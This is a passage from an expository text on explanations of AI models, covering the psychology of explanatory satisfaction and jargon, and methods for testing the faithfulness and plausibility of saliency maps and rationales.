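| It will be useful to me | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| It reveals a genuine pattern | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| It required expertise | 0.09 | (0.02) |
| It is simple or complex | (0.02) | 0.15 |
| It applies broadly | (0.01) | (0.02) |

Ratings of useful learning predicted satisfaction in both studies, and breadth had no separate effect in either. With the children's book, people were more satisfied by answers they called complex, but this link disappeared when the analysis included the other ratings. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that people who call an explanation complex may mean that it contains a lot of information. This would help reconcile the disease experiments, in which the researchers counted the causes and people preferred fewer,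 with studies in which people rated complexity themselves and preferred more.

In the textbook study, however, people's satisfaction was unrelated to their scores on four multiple-choice questions about what they had read (−0.04). Their scores were also unrelated to how much they thought they had learned. The test was crude, since only two questions concerned the explanation itself rather than incidental details. Nobody took the test before reading, so a high score might have reflected what a person already knew.

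Liquin and Lombrozo therefore asked 320 other people to write down the textbook answers from memory, as if explaining them to someone else. A program measured how closely each attempt matched the original's meaning. People recalled satisfying explanations slightly better (0.12), but multiple-choice scores were again unrelated to satisfaction. On the seven-point scale, people who remembered nothing of an explanation had rated it only about half a point less satisfying than those who remembered something.

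All of these explanations came from textbooks, so few were bad. In a fourth study, 525 people read a mixture of good explanations and bad ones, such as circular explanations that restated the finding. They were more satisfied with the good ones, by 0.46 standard deviations, and remembered them better, so satisfaction did help to separate good explanations from bad. But satisfaction was only faintly related to recall among the good explanations (0.08) and unrelated to it among the bad ones (−0.03). Perceived learning followed the same pattern.

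A fifth study tested whether perceived learning causes satisfaction. Liquin and Lombrozo told 101 people that a short assessment would identify the kinds of explanation they learned from best, then showed them ten explanations labelled "high learning" or "low learning". The assessment was fake and the labels were random. People thought they had learned more from the explanations labelled "high", by 0.22 standard deviations, and were more satisfied with them, by 0.24. The label did not affect how much an explanation reminded them of a film or television programme, so people were not simply giving higher ratings after reading the word "high". For another 103 people, the labels predicted satisfaction instead, and the "high" label raised perceived learning by 0.29 standard deviations.

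Each feeling therefore seems to influence the other. The two may even be hard to tell apart, although people's ratings of them were far from identical. People who believe an explanation suits them may also rate it higher on any desirable quality, and a question about television can't rule that out.

The evidence on curiosity was mixed. People who found an answer satisfying were more curious about follow-up questions (0.32), but they were also somewhat more curious about unrelated questions (0.17). Satisfaction did not reduce their curiosity about the original question, as it should have if it meant they had learned what they wanted to know. Liquin and Lombrozo conclude that satisfaction is "imperfectly aligned" with learning. It guides people towards explanations that seem to teach them something, and is as good a guide as their sense of what they have learned.

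### Irrelevant science

That sense can be wrong. Researchers have found several ways to make an explanation more satisfying without explaining anything more, and the best known is to add neuroscience to an explanation of a psychological finding. For example, people who watch a rapid series of pictures often miss the second of two houses. A good explanation is that they are still processing the first house and have too little attention left. A bad one is that they miss the second house because it comes later. Adding that brain scans showed activity in frontal areas involved in attention improves neither explanation, because it was already clear that the task involved attention.

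Added neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, and people might like the length. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the two effects in a study of 322 people and found that each raised satisfaction independently. Another 255 people compared good and bad explanations directly and could generally pick out the good one. The same researchers later found a similar effect in several other sciences when an explanation included what they call reductive details, which refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological.

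In their fourth study, Liquin and Lombrozo used some of these materials to find out why the details appeal to people. Experts had confirmed that the details explained nothing further, but including them raised satisfaction by 0.10 standard deviations and perceived learning by 0.17, without improving recall. When the analysis controlled for how much people thought they had learned about the question, the details had no remaining effect on satisfaction. People apparently liked the details because they mistook them for part of the answer. But this analysis assumes that perceived learning produces satisfaction and not the reverse, and the fake assessment showed that both happen.

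The effect of reductive detail is small. In the same study, the quality of the explanation had an effect more than four times as large. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) found no effect of reductive detail in three online experiments, although some of their materials and procedures were identical to the originals. They suggest that the effect was weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time. Irrelevant science is therefore unlikely to make a bad explanation seem as good as a good one, at least for readers like their participants.

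### Why jargon works

The evidence about technical language is stronger. Earlier studies disagreed about whether jargon makes explanations seem better or worse, and *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) resolved much of the disagreement in nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why food waste in landfills increases greenhouse gas emissions. A circular answer was that the waste undergoes chemical transformations that produce greenhouse gases. A version of this answer with jargon specified that the transformations were hydrolysis and acidogenesis. A complete answer described how microorganisms turn the decomposing waste into acids, which bacteria then turn into methane where there is no oxygen.

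The first three experiments, with about 730 people each, compared circular, partial and complete explanations of other phenomena, such as why some sweets give off sparks of light when crushed. Cruz and Lombrozo either added jargon to the plain text or replaced plain words with it. The table shows how many points this changed ratings on a seven-point scale. Changes in brackets could be due to chance.

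| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | (−0.10) | −0.48 |
| Partial | (−0.02) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | (−0.08) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Replacing plain words with jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, even though people found the jargon versions of them harder to understand.

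Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice something missing from a circular explanation and assume that the jargon supplies it. In a further experiment, 1,014 people also rated how many gaps each explanation had. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction. Jargon also made the writer sound like an expert, but it did so for complete explanations as well as circular ones, so this effect alone can't explain why only circular explanations became more satisfying.

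Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying even if people did not understand it. In another experiment, Cruz and Lombrozo replaced the real terms with invented ones such as "dryholysis", and 509 people still found the circular explanations more satisfying and thought they had fewer gaps. The effect also appeared when 1,012 people read the explanations as social media posts.

It is sometimes reasonable to be satisfied by a term one doesn't understand. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2012) describes laypeople's understanding of how things work as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. But he argues that scientists may not be so different, and that science succeeds because they learn to draw on what others understand. A reader who sees "acidogenesis" may reasonably assume that somebody knows the missing step and that she could look it up, but she would be wrong to count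 that person's understanding as her own. In the first three experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true.

### Trying to explain it oneself

People can sometimes correct this mistake by trying to explain the phenomenon themselves. Cruz and Lombrozo had 512 people rate two circular explanations, one with jargon and one without, then write their own explanations of the same phenomena and rate the originals again. Satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain version rose by 0.13, so the advantage of jargon shrank from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. In a separate experiment, asking people a follow-up question they could answer only if they knew the missing steps reduced jargon's advantage from about 0.95 points to about 0.55.

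Writing also changed what people thought of their own abilities. They had read about one phenomenon with jargon and another in plain words, and before writing, they expected others to think better of their explanation of the first. But among 374 people whose answers Cruz and Lombrozo examined closely, only 22 per cent of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. Another 421 people then rated these explanations. When a writer had left out the jargon, her forecast before writing was essentially unrelated to her rating (a correlation of 0.06), and her forecast after writing was slightly better (0.16). On average, people underrated the explanations they wrote after reading jargon, although Cruz and Lombrozo had expected them to overrate them. The jargon seems to have made people worse at judging which of their explanations were good, without making them overconfident in general.

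The idea of having people explain things came from research on what Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. People believe they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Waytz (2017) gives the example of a refrigerator, which most people would say they understand but few could explain step by step.

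*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a difficult question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and then read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain and fell further after the question. After reading the expert's explanation, they judged that their initial understanding had been shallow.

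The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta. So although any difficult task might make people more modest, they seem to be especially bad at judging whether they know how something works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse this with knowing what it does or how to use it, partly because "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone who asks it about a wireless speaker usually wants to connect a phone, not learn about radio waves. Similarly, the loan applicant could feel that she understands the program because she knows it uses income and debt, without knowing how it combines them.

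### When explaining makes learning worse

Trying to explain something shows people what they don't know, but it can also lead them to believe in a pattern that isn't reliable. As the last section described, people who explained why creatures were glorps or drents were better at finding a rule that fitted all of them. Williams and Lombrozo, in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, attribute this benefit to a search for unifying patterns. If they are right, explaining should do harm when the pattern has exceptions.

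In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this with 240 people who learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could sort them all by memorising colours. Each also had a feature suited to a cold or a warm climate, such as treads for driving on glaciers. For half of the people, every Dax was a cold-climate vehicle and every Kez a warm-climate one. For the other half, two of the ten vehicles broke this rule, and which two could change each round, so only colour was reliable. After seeing the correct answer for each vehicle, people either explained why it might belong to its type or said aloud whatever they were thinking. They continued until they had sorted all ten correctly or completed 15 rounds.

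When the rule had exceptions, 52 per cent of the people who explained never sorted all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought aloud. When the rule was reliable, those who explained were slightly faster, though this could have been chance. With either rule, people who explained learned more about the climate features and less about the colours.

In a second experiment, 164 people tried to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted giving, either perfectly or with two exceptions each, while names and photographs always identified the person. Half of the participants explained each individual's behaviour as they studied it, and the rest expected to explain it later. Explaining made no difference when the patterns were perfect, but when there were exceptions, people who explained made more errors, especially about the individuals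 who broke the pattern. They were still making more of these errors in the fifth and last round.

Writing an explanation made people more critical in the jargon experiments but less attentive to exceptions in the vehicle experiments. The kind of fault may explain the difference. Someone who tries to explain how landfill waste becomes methane soon reaches a step she can't fill in, but she can easily explain why a vehicle with treads is a Dax without noticing that the same rule fails for two of the other vehicles. Having people explain a model's decision in their own words might therefore expose a vague explanation but strengthen their belief in a rule that is mostly right. This is a conjecture, since neither set of experiments compared the two kinds of fault.

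### Being picky, and whether it helps with a machine

People are bad at judging what an explanation has taught them, yet they learn a lot by asking for explanations. In 2023 the two psychologists who ran the satisfaction studies argued that people learn well because they are selective about what they want explained and which answers they accept, an idea they call "picky with a purpose". For example, someone who finds a soggy pie crust asks why it is soggy, not why the clock reads 1.37, and won't accept the big bang as an answer.

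The psychologists have better evidence for curiosity than for satisfaction. In one task, a mathematical model could calculate how much people should expect to learn from each answer, and people were more curious about the answers from which they should expect to learn more. For satisfaction, the psychologists offer two possibilities. A person's sense of having learned may be reliable enough to be useful even though it is often wrong. Or the benefit may come from the search, because someone who wants a satisfying explanation looks for broad patterns and often finds real ones. Dissatisfaction matters too, since young children who receive an incomplete explanation are more likely to look for further information. The psychologists present the long-run benefit as a proposal that still needs testing.

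The defence is plausible for pie crusts. A baker who wrongly blames the oven will bake again and may notice that a crust from a different oven is soggy too. Over a lifetime, people also learn roughly which explanations of ordinary things work. The defence would cover a loan program or a neural network only if people had similar chances to find out that they were wrong. The applicant has seen one decision. To test an explanation, she would have to be able to change the debt or the income, predict what the program would return and compare her prediction with the result. Liquin and Lombrozo themselves think that using an explanation to make predictions or plan interventions would be a better test of learning than recalling it.

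A bad explanation would also have to leave people dissatisfied, so that they had a reason to keep asking. Circular explanations in plain language do this fairly well, but jargon hides what is missing. Cruz and Lombrozo worry that language models could learn from their training data that people like jargon and then use it by default, though they did not test this. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may think they know whatever they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI system, and that this illusion will grow as such answers become easier to get. It is also less safe to trust that somebody understands the missing step when the explanation is about a neural network, because its engineers may not know how it reached a particular output.

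Trying to explain how something works usually makes people less confident that they understand it, but the effect may be weaker for machines. Cadario and colleagues (2021) had people try to explain how a doctor or an AI system decides whether a skin blemish might be cancerous. The attempt lowered people's confidence in their understanding less for the AI system than for the doctor. They may have claimed to understand the AI system less to begin with, and so had less overconfidence to correct.

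Searching for broad patterns would help only if the machine followed some. A program that refuses nearly everyone with high debt but treats a few combinations of features differently resembles the vehicles with two exceptions, and people who try to explain its decisions may overlook the exceptions. According to the 2023 reply, a person might learn a good deal from a deep neural network's accurate predictions without getting any explanatory satisfaction, so people who relied on satisfaction could also turn down something useful.

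Even a patient and curious applicant needs an explanation that is true of the program. Liquin and Lombrozo point out that people can remember a completely false explanation well. If the officer's reply misdescribed the program, an applicant who memorized it would get full marks on a recall test but be wrong about why the bank refused her.

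## Faithfulness: whether an explanation reports what the model did

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. The usual definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which separates faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation. The paper uses "reasoning process" to mean whatever computation produced the model's output, which need not resemble human thought.

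Confusing the two properties can do harm. Suppose a judge sees a program's estimate that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the program's real basis. An unconvincing explanation would at least make the judge suspicious, so a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case, as Jacovi and Goldberg suggest.

### Why people's judgements cannot measure it

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against checking an explanation by asking people whether it is right. Anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's computation would already understand that computation and would not need the explanation. Everyone else can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how to do the task, which measures plausibility. Comparing it with reasons that people have marked as correct also measures plausibility. A faithful explanation of a model's mistake may have to cite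 a reason that no sensible person would give.

Measuring whether an explanation helps people make better decisions does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random nouns and verbs, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A real system would rarely be able to detect when the model was wrong. But if explanations merely tend to look better when the model is right, they will still help people make better decisions, whether or not they are faithful.

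Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that "inherently interpretable", a label for models that supposedly display their own workings, is a claim to test like any other. For example, many language models compute attention weights, which set how much each word draws on every other word. Researchers used to read these weights as explanations, but later studies cast doubt on that reading.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think that faithfulness comes in degrees. Researchers had often treated it as all or nothing and looked for a counterexample to show that an explanation was unfaithful. They can nearly always find one, because an explanation simplifies the computation and so must be wrong somewhere. "It refuses people with high debt" might describe a loan program accurately for most applicants but not for the few with high debt and a very high income. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask for which models, tasks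 and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. They left open how to measure this.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers cannot look up a neural network's reasoning and compare it with an explanation, so they test for something that should be true if the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests, which they describe but do not defend.

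The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions must be unfaithful. When the explanation is itself a small model, such as a list of rules, the assumption also lets testers judge its faithfulness by how often its predictions match the original's. But two loan programs could both refuse anyone whose debt exceeds half their income, one by dividing debt by income and the other by looking up the answer in a table. Their outputs would always match, but a faithful explanation would have to describe them differently.

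The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar. Testers who rely on it change an input slightly without changing the output, then check that the explanation also stays the same. Suppose a program first refuses anyone who earns less than 20,000, then refuses anyone left who owes more than 10,000. It refuses an applicant who earns 19,990 and owes 10,010 without looking at her debt. If she earned 20 more, it would refuse her because of the debt, so a faithful explanation would change completely and fail the test. An explanation can also be stable without explaining anything. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the most stable explanation gives every input the same scores.

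The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. People rely on it when they read a heat map one word at a time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example where a claim and a passage of evidence both contain the name "Rodney". The match supports the verdict, but a separate score for each word cannot show it. The loan program with the table of four probabilities also violates the assumption, since low income and high debt together added 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects.

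Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that all three assumptions fail for language models:

- **Models:** The same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single output is poor evidence that two models agree.
- **Predictions:** Removing a comma can change the answer, so two inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model.
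- **Linearity:** A model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training. Language models can still label a review as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a sentiment.

Randomness is the easiest of these problems to deal with. Language models usually pick each word at random according to probabilities they have computed, so a tester can compare the probabilities or average over many runs. Sensitivity to wording is harder, because testers have no safe way to decide which inputs count as similar. If a comma changes how a model reaches its answer, a faithful explanation should change as well. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if a model gives the same answer after the words cited in an explanation are deleted, this can also be evidence that the explanation is wrong.

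### Deleting words

Most automatic tests of faithfulness delete or alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined two such measures for rationales. Let *f(x)* be the probability that a model gives its chosen answer given the text *x*, *r* the rationale, and *x∖r* the text without the rationale.

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r)\qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

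A good rationale scores high on comprehensiveness, because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on, and low on sufficiency, because those words should be nearly enough on their own. If a method scores every word, the tester has to decide how many of the highest-scoring words to use as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the rationales people had marked, and also tried several fixed percentages of the text.

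Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores mean little without a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of the input, on film reviews. LIME scored 0.19 for comprehensiveness and 0.09 for sufficiency, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for words ranked at random. The researchers offered the measures as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

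Yeh and colleagues defined a measure for attributions, which they call infidelity:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I\cdot\phi-[\,f(x)-f(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *φ* is the list of scores and *I* is a change to the input, drawn at random from a range the tester chooses. For deletions, *I* has a 1 for each deleted word and a 0 for each word that stays. *I·φ* is then the sum of the deleted words' scores, which is the fall in output that the attribution predicts. The square brackets contain the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, so lower is better.

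These measures can disagree. Suppose a model reads the review "superb, never dull" and returns the probability that the review is positive. A tester deletes some of the words and gets these results.

| Words left in the review | Probability that it is positive |
|---|---|
| superb, never, dull | 0.90 |
| superb | 0.85 |
| never | 0.60 |
| superb, dull | 0.50 |
| never, dull | 0.80 |

One method offers "superb" as the rationale and another offers "never".

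| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.90 − 0.85 = **0.05** | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| never | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.50 = **0.40** |

"Superb" is the better rationale on sufficiency and "never" is the better one on comprehensiveness, and both results are correct. "Superb" is nearly enough for the prediction by itself, but the model can make the same prediction without it because "never dull" is also praise. "Never" supports the prediction much less by itself, but removing it leaves a review that describes the film as dull.

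An attribution's infidelity depends on which deletions the tester chooses, so it does not settle which attribution is more faithful. Suppose one attribution gives "superb" 0.10 and "never" 0.40, a second gives them 0.30 and 0.05, and both give "dull" 0. If the tester deletes only "superb" or only "never", the output falls by 0.10 or 0.40 respectively. The first attribution predicts these falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0, while the second's is about 0.08. If the tester instead deletes everything except "superb" or everything except "never", the output falls by 0.05 or 0.30 respectively. The second attribution then has an infidelity of 0, and the first has an infidelity of about 0.08.

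Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, are best when the tester deletes groups of features and weights the groups in a particular way. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature, is best for tiny changes to one feature at a time. A method will therefore score best if a researcher tests it on the changes that suit it.

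### What follows when tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of these three measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses one model with four on-off features and three attributions for the same output. Switching a feature on never lowers this model's output, so the conflict can arise without an awkward word like "dull".

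They argue that the measures capture different quantities. A rationale can mean that the prediction depends on the selected words, or that those words are enough to produce it. Requiring the explanation to be accurate doesn't settle which meaning to test, so whoever runs a test should choose based on the explanation's purpose and justify the choice.

Their example is the notice American lenders must send giving their principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with Shapley values that compare the applicant with an approved one. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the approved applicant should be someone who only just qualified, because the notice should show the refused applicant where she fell short. One of the methods in the official guidance likewise compares her with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's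 researchers allowed for such a choice, but used a more favourable profile in their illustration.

The purpose of the notice does not determine how to treat interactions between factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named reasons would. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

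Ranking each factor by what happens when it alone changes would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would show no effect for either. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that handles both cases.

Choosing a test to suit the purpose is sensible, but it also lets a company pick one that its method passes. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to publish their choices and reasons. Choosing the test before seeing any scores would also help prevent this.

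### Inputs that nobody would write

Deletion tests also measure how a model handles inputs with missing words. Real reviews don't consist of the single word "never", so the model's output of 0.60 for it may reflect how it processes fragments rather than whole reviews.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the comprehensiveness scores of explanations without changing the explanations or predictions for whole texts. They gave a text classifier a detector that recognised whether a text was whole, was only a rationale or had lost its rationale. The classifier handled whole texts as before, but the system set the probability of the original answer to 1 for a rationale alone and to 0 for a text without its rationale. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For words highlighted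 at random, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, which was higher than any of the real methods had scored without the detector.

An honest developer would not add such a detector, but an ordinary model may also treat fragments differently from whole texts. Some researchers retrain the model on damaged inputs so that these inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. But Hsia and colleagues point out that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining.

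With images, testers must also decide what replaces the deleted parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied this with a model that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. For 116 test scans, they removed patches in order of importance according to each saliency map and tracked the model's confidence. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. They replaced patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan, or used attention masking, which blocks a patch's influence inside the model. The table compares the two best saliency methods with removing patches at random.

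| How patches were removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, even the best maps did hardly better than random order. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, and it probably disrupted the model wherever it appeared. A researcher who had tried only black might have concluded that none of the methods worked. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of methods depends on how patches are removed. The evidence for this is weaker, at least for the top methods, because the same two led every time and the differences between them were within the margin of error.

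Another choice, whether to use class-specific maps, did reverse a ranking. Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class, such as "malignant", while a map of the model's last layer of attention is the same for every class. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues combined Grad-CAM's maps across the classes. With attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475, behind last-layer attention at 0.407, so part of its lead had come from using a map specific to the class being explained.

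A badly chosen measure can give a good score to a map that contains no information. Average drop is the percentage by which a model's confidence falls when it is given only the highlighted part of an image, so it is a form of sufficiency. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) invented a map called Fake-CAM that highlights the whole image except for one pixel in the corner. They tested it on 50,000 photographs with an image classifier called VGG-16. Its average drop was 0.15 per cent, against 66.42 for Grad-CAM and 26.13 for the best real method, because the classifier was still given almost the whole image.

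Removing the highlighted pixels before the others revealed the trick. The area under the confidence curve was 32.87 for Fake-CAM and 11.12 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Adding pixels back in order of importance did not reveal it on this network, where Fake-CAM scored 35.70 and Grad-CAM 19.56 (higher is better). On the five other networks in the study, Fake-CAM came last on that second test.

Poppi and colleagues recommend a combined score that penalises maps for highlighting too much, and Fake-CAM scores close to zero on it. But if a model did use the whole image, a faithful map would need to be large, and this score would penalise it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, reports that average drop is still used and lists it alongside deletion and insertion tests.

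### Scrambling the model

The randomization test changes the model rather than the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced it when researchers often judged saliency maps by eye. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so replacing them with random numbers leaves it unable to recognise anything. However good a map looks, it cannot reflect what the model learned if it stays almost the same after the weights are replaced.

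Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of an image classifier one block of layers at a time, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. Maps made with the gradient or Grad-CAM changed, but those made with guided backpropagation, which discards the negative parts of the gradient as it works back through the network, stayed nearly the same even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without any trained model. A viewer has no reason to doubt such a map, because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird".

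In a related test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had recognised its shape.

Some methods gave mixed results. In maps made with integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of the model, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image stays visible whatever the gradients are. Whether the method passes the test depends on whether the tester considers the signs of the scores.

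Later work made a failed test harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, so its earlier failure may have been due more to the task than to the method. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model. These papers weaken the case against guided backpropagation, but the edge detector still shows that a map can look convincing without using a model at all.

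Passing a randomization test shows only that a method's maps depend on the model's weights. The method could highlight the wrong regions and still produce different ones when the weights change. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps for a new image classifier changed a great deal after randomization, but it goes too far in taking this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

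## Plausibility: whether an explanation matches the reasons a person would give

Researchers can measure the plausibility of an explanation by asking people how convincing it is. They can also ask people to mark the parts of an input that justify an answer, then calculate how much the explanation overlaps with those marks. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, call these the broad and narrow senses of plausibility.

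Overlap takes less work to measure, because one set of human marks can be used to test any number of methods. A common measure is intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the person's marks and the map's highlights by the total area they cover together. If a person marks 40 squares of an image, the map highlights 50 and they share 30, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. For text, the HateExplain dataset contains the words that people highlighted to justify their decisions about whether posts were hateful. But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, points out that overlap cannot be used for explanations written in sentences, because there are no marks to compare them with.

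Jin and colleagues cite a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than measured any other criterion.

The parts people mark as relevant are not always a good guide to what people need. Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, describe an earlier study in which people ranked the segments of a scene by how relevant they were to recognising it. These people ranked the main object first and neglected its surroundings. Other people then needed fewer segments to recognise the scenes when an attribution method had ranked the segments than when a person had.

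### Plausible, faithful, both or neither

Jin and colleagues use the example of a program that tells bees from flies. Suppose most of the bees in its training photographs were sitting on flowers. The program might have learned to use either the insect or the flower, and a saliency map might highlight either one.

| | The map highlights the insect | The map highlights the flower |
|---|---|---|
| **The program relies on the insect** | Plausible and faithful | Neither plausible nor faithful |
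| **The program relies on the flower** | Plausible but unfaithful | Faithful but implausible |

A program that relies on the flower has learned a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. It will call a fly on a daisy a bee. A faithful map would expose this fault by highlighting the flower, but it would look wrong, and a researcher who scored maps by overlap would mark it down. A map that highlighted the insect would get a high score and hide the fault. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that vision transformers, a common type of image network, often take such shortcuts, relying on backgrounds and even watermarks.

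Someone who sees a highlighted flower cannot tell from the map alone whether the problem is in the program or the map. She would need one of the faithfulness tests to find out.

An explanation can also be plausible and faithful when the answer is wrong. The program might base its answer only on the insect and still mistake a fly for a bee. A map that accurately showed this would make the wrong answer look well founded. Jin and colleagues call any plausible explanation of a wrong answer a misleading explanation.

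### How people read a saliency map

People may judge plausibility even when nobody asks them to. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that a viewer starts by assuming that an AI system will answer as she would. She then compares the saliency map with the one she would have drawn for each possible answer. The better it matches her drawing for an answer, the more she believes that the system gave that answer. For an image *x*, a map *e* and an answer *c*, the theory combines Bayes' rule with a rule for comparing maps:

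$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}\qquad\quad p(e\mid c,x)\propto e^{-\lambda\,(1-\text{sim}(e,\,d_c))}$$

*P(c|x)* is what the viewer expects before she sees the map, and *d_c* is the map that people draw for answer *c*. The similarity *sim* is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they do not overlap. The number *λ* sets how sharply a mismatch counts against an answer. (The *e* that is raised to a power is the mathematical constant, about 2.72.)

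Suppose a photograph could be labelled "toaster" or "quill", and a viewer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the system chose "toaster". The map has a similarity of 0.8 to the drawings for "quill" and 0.2 to those for "toaster". If *λ* is 5, the map is about 20 times as likely if the system chose "quill" as if it chose "toaster", and her belief that it chose "quill" rises from 30 to about 90 per cent. If the map instead highlights a corner that matches both sets of drawings equally badly, her belief stays at 30 per cent. The theory therefore implies that viewers may learn very little about which answer the system gave from a faithful map of an unexpected shortcut.

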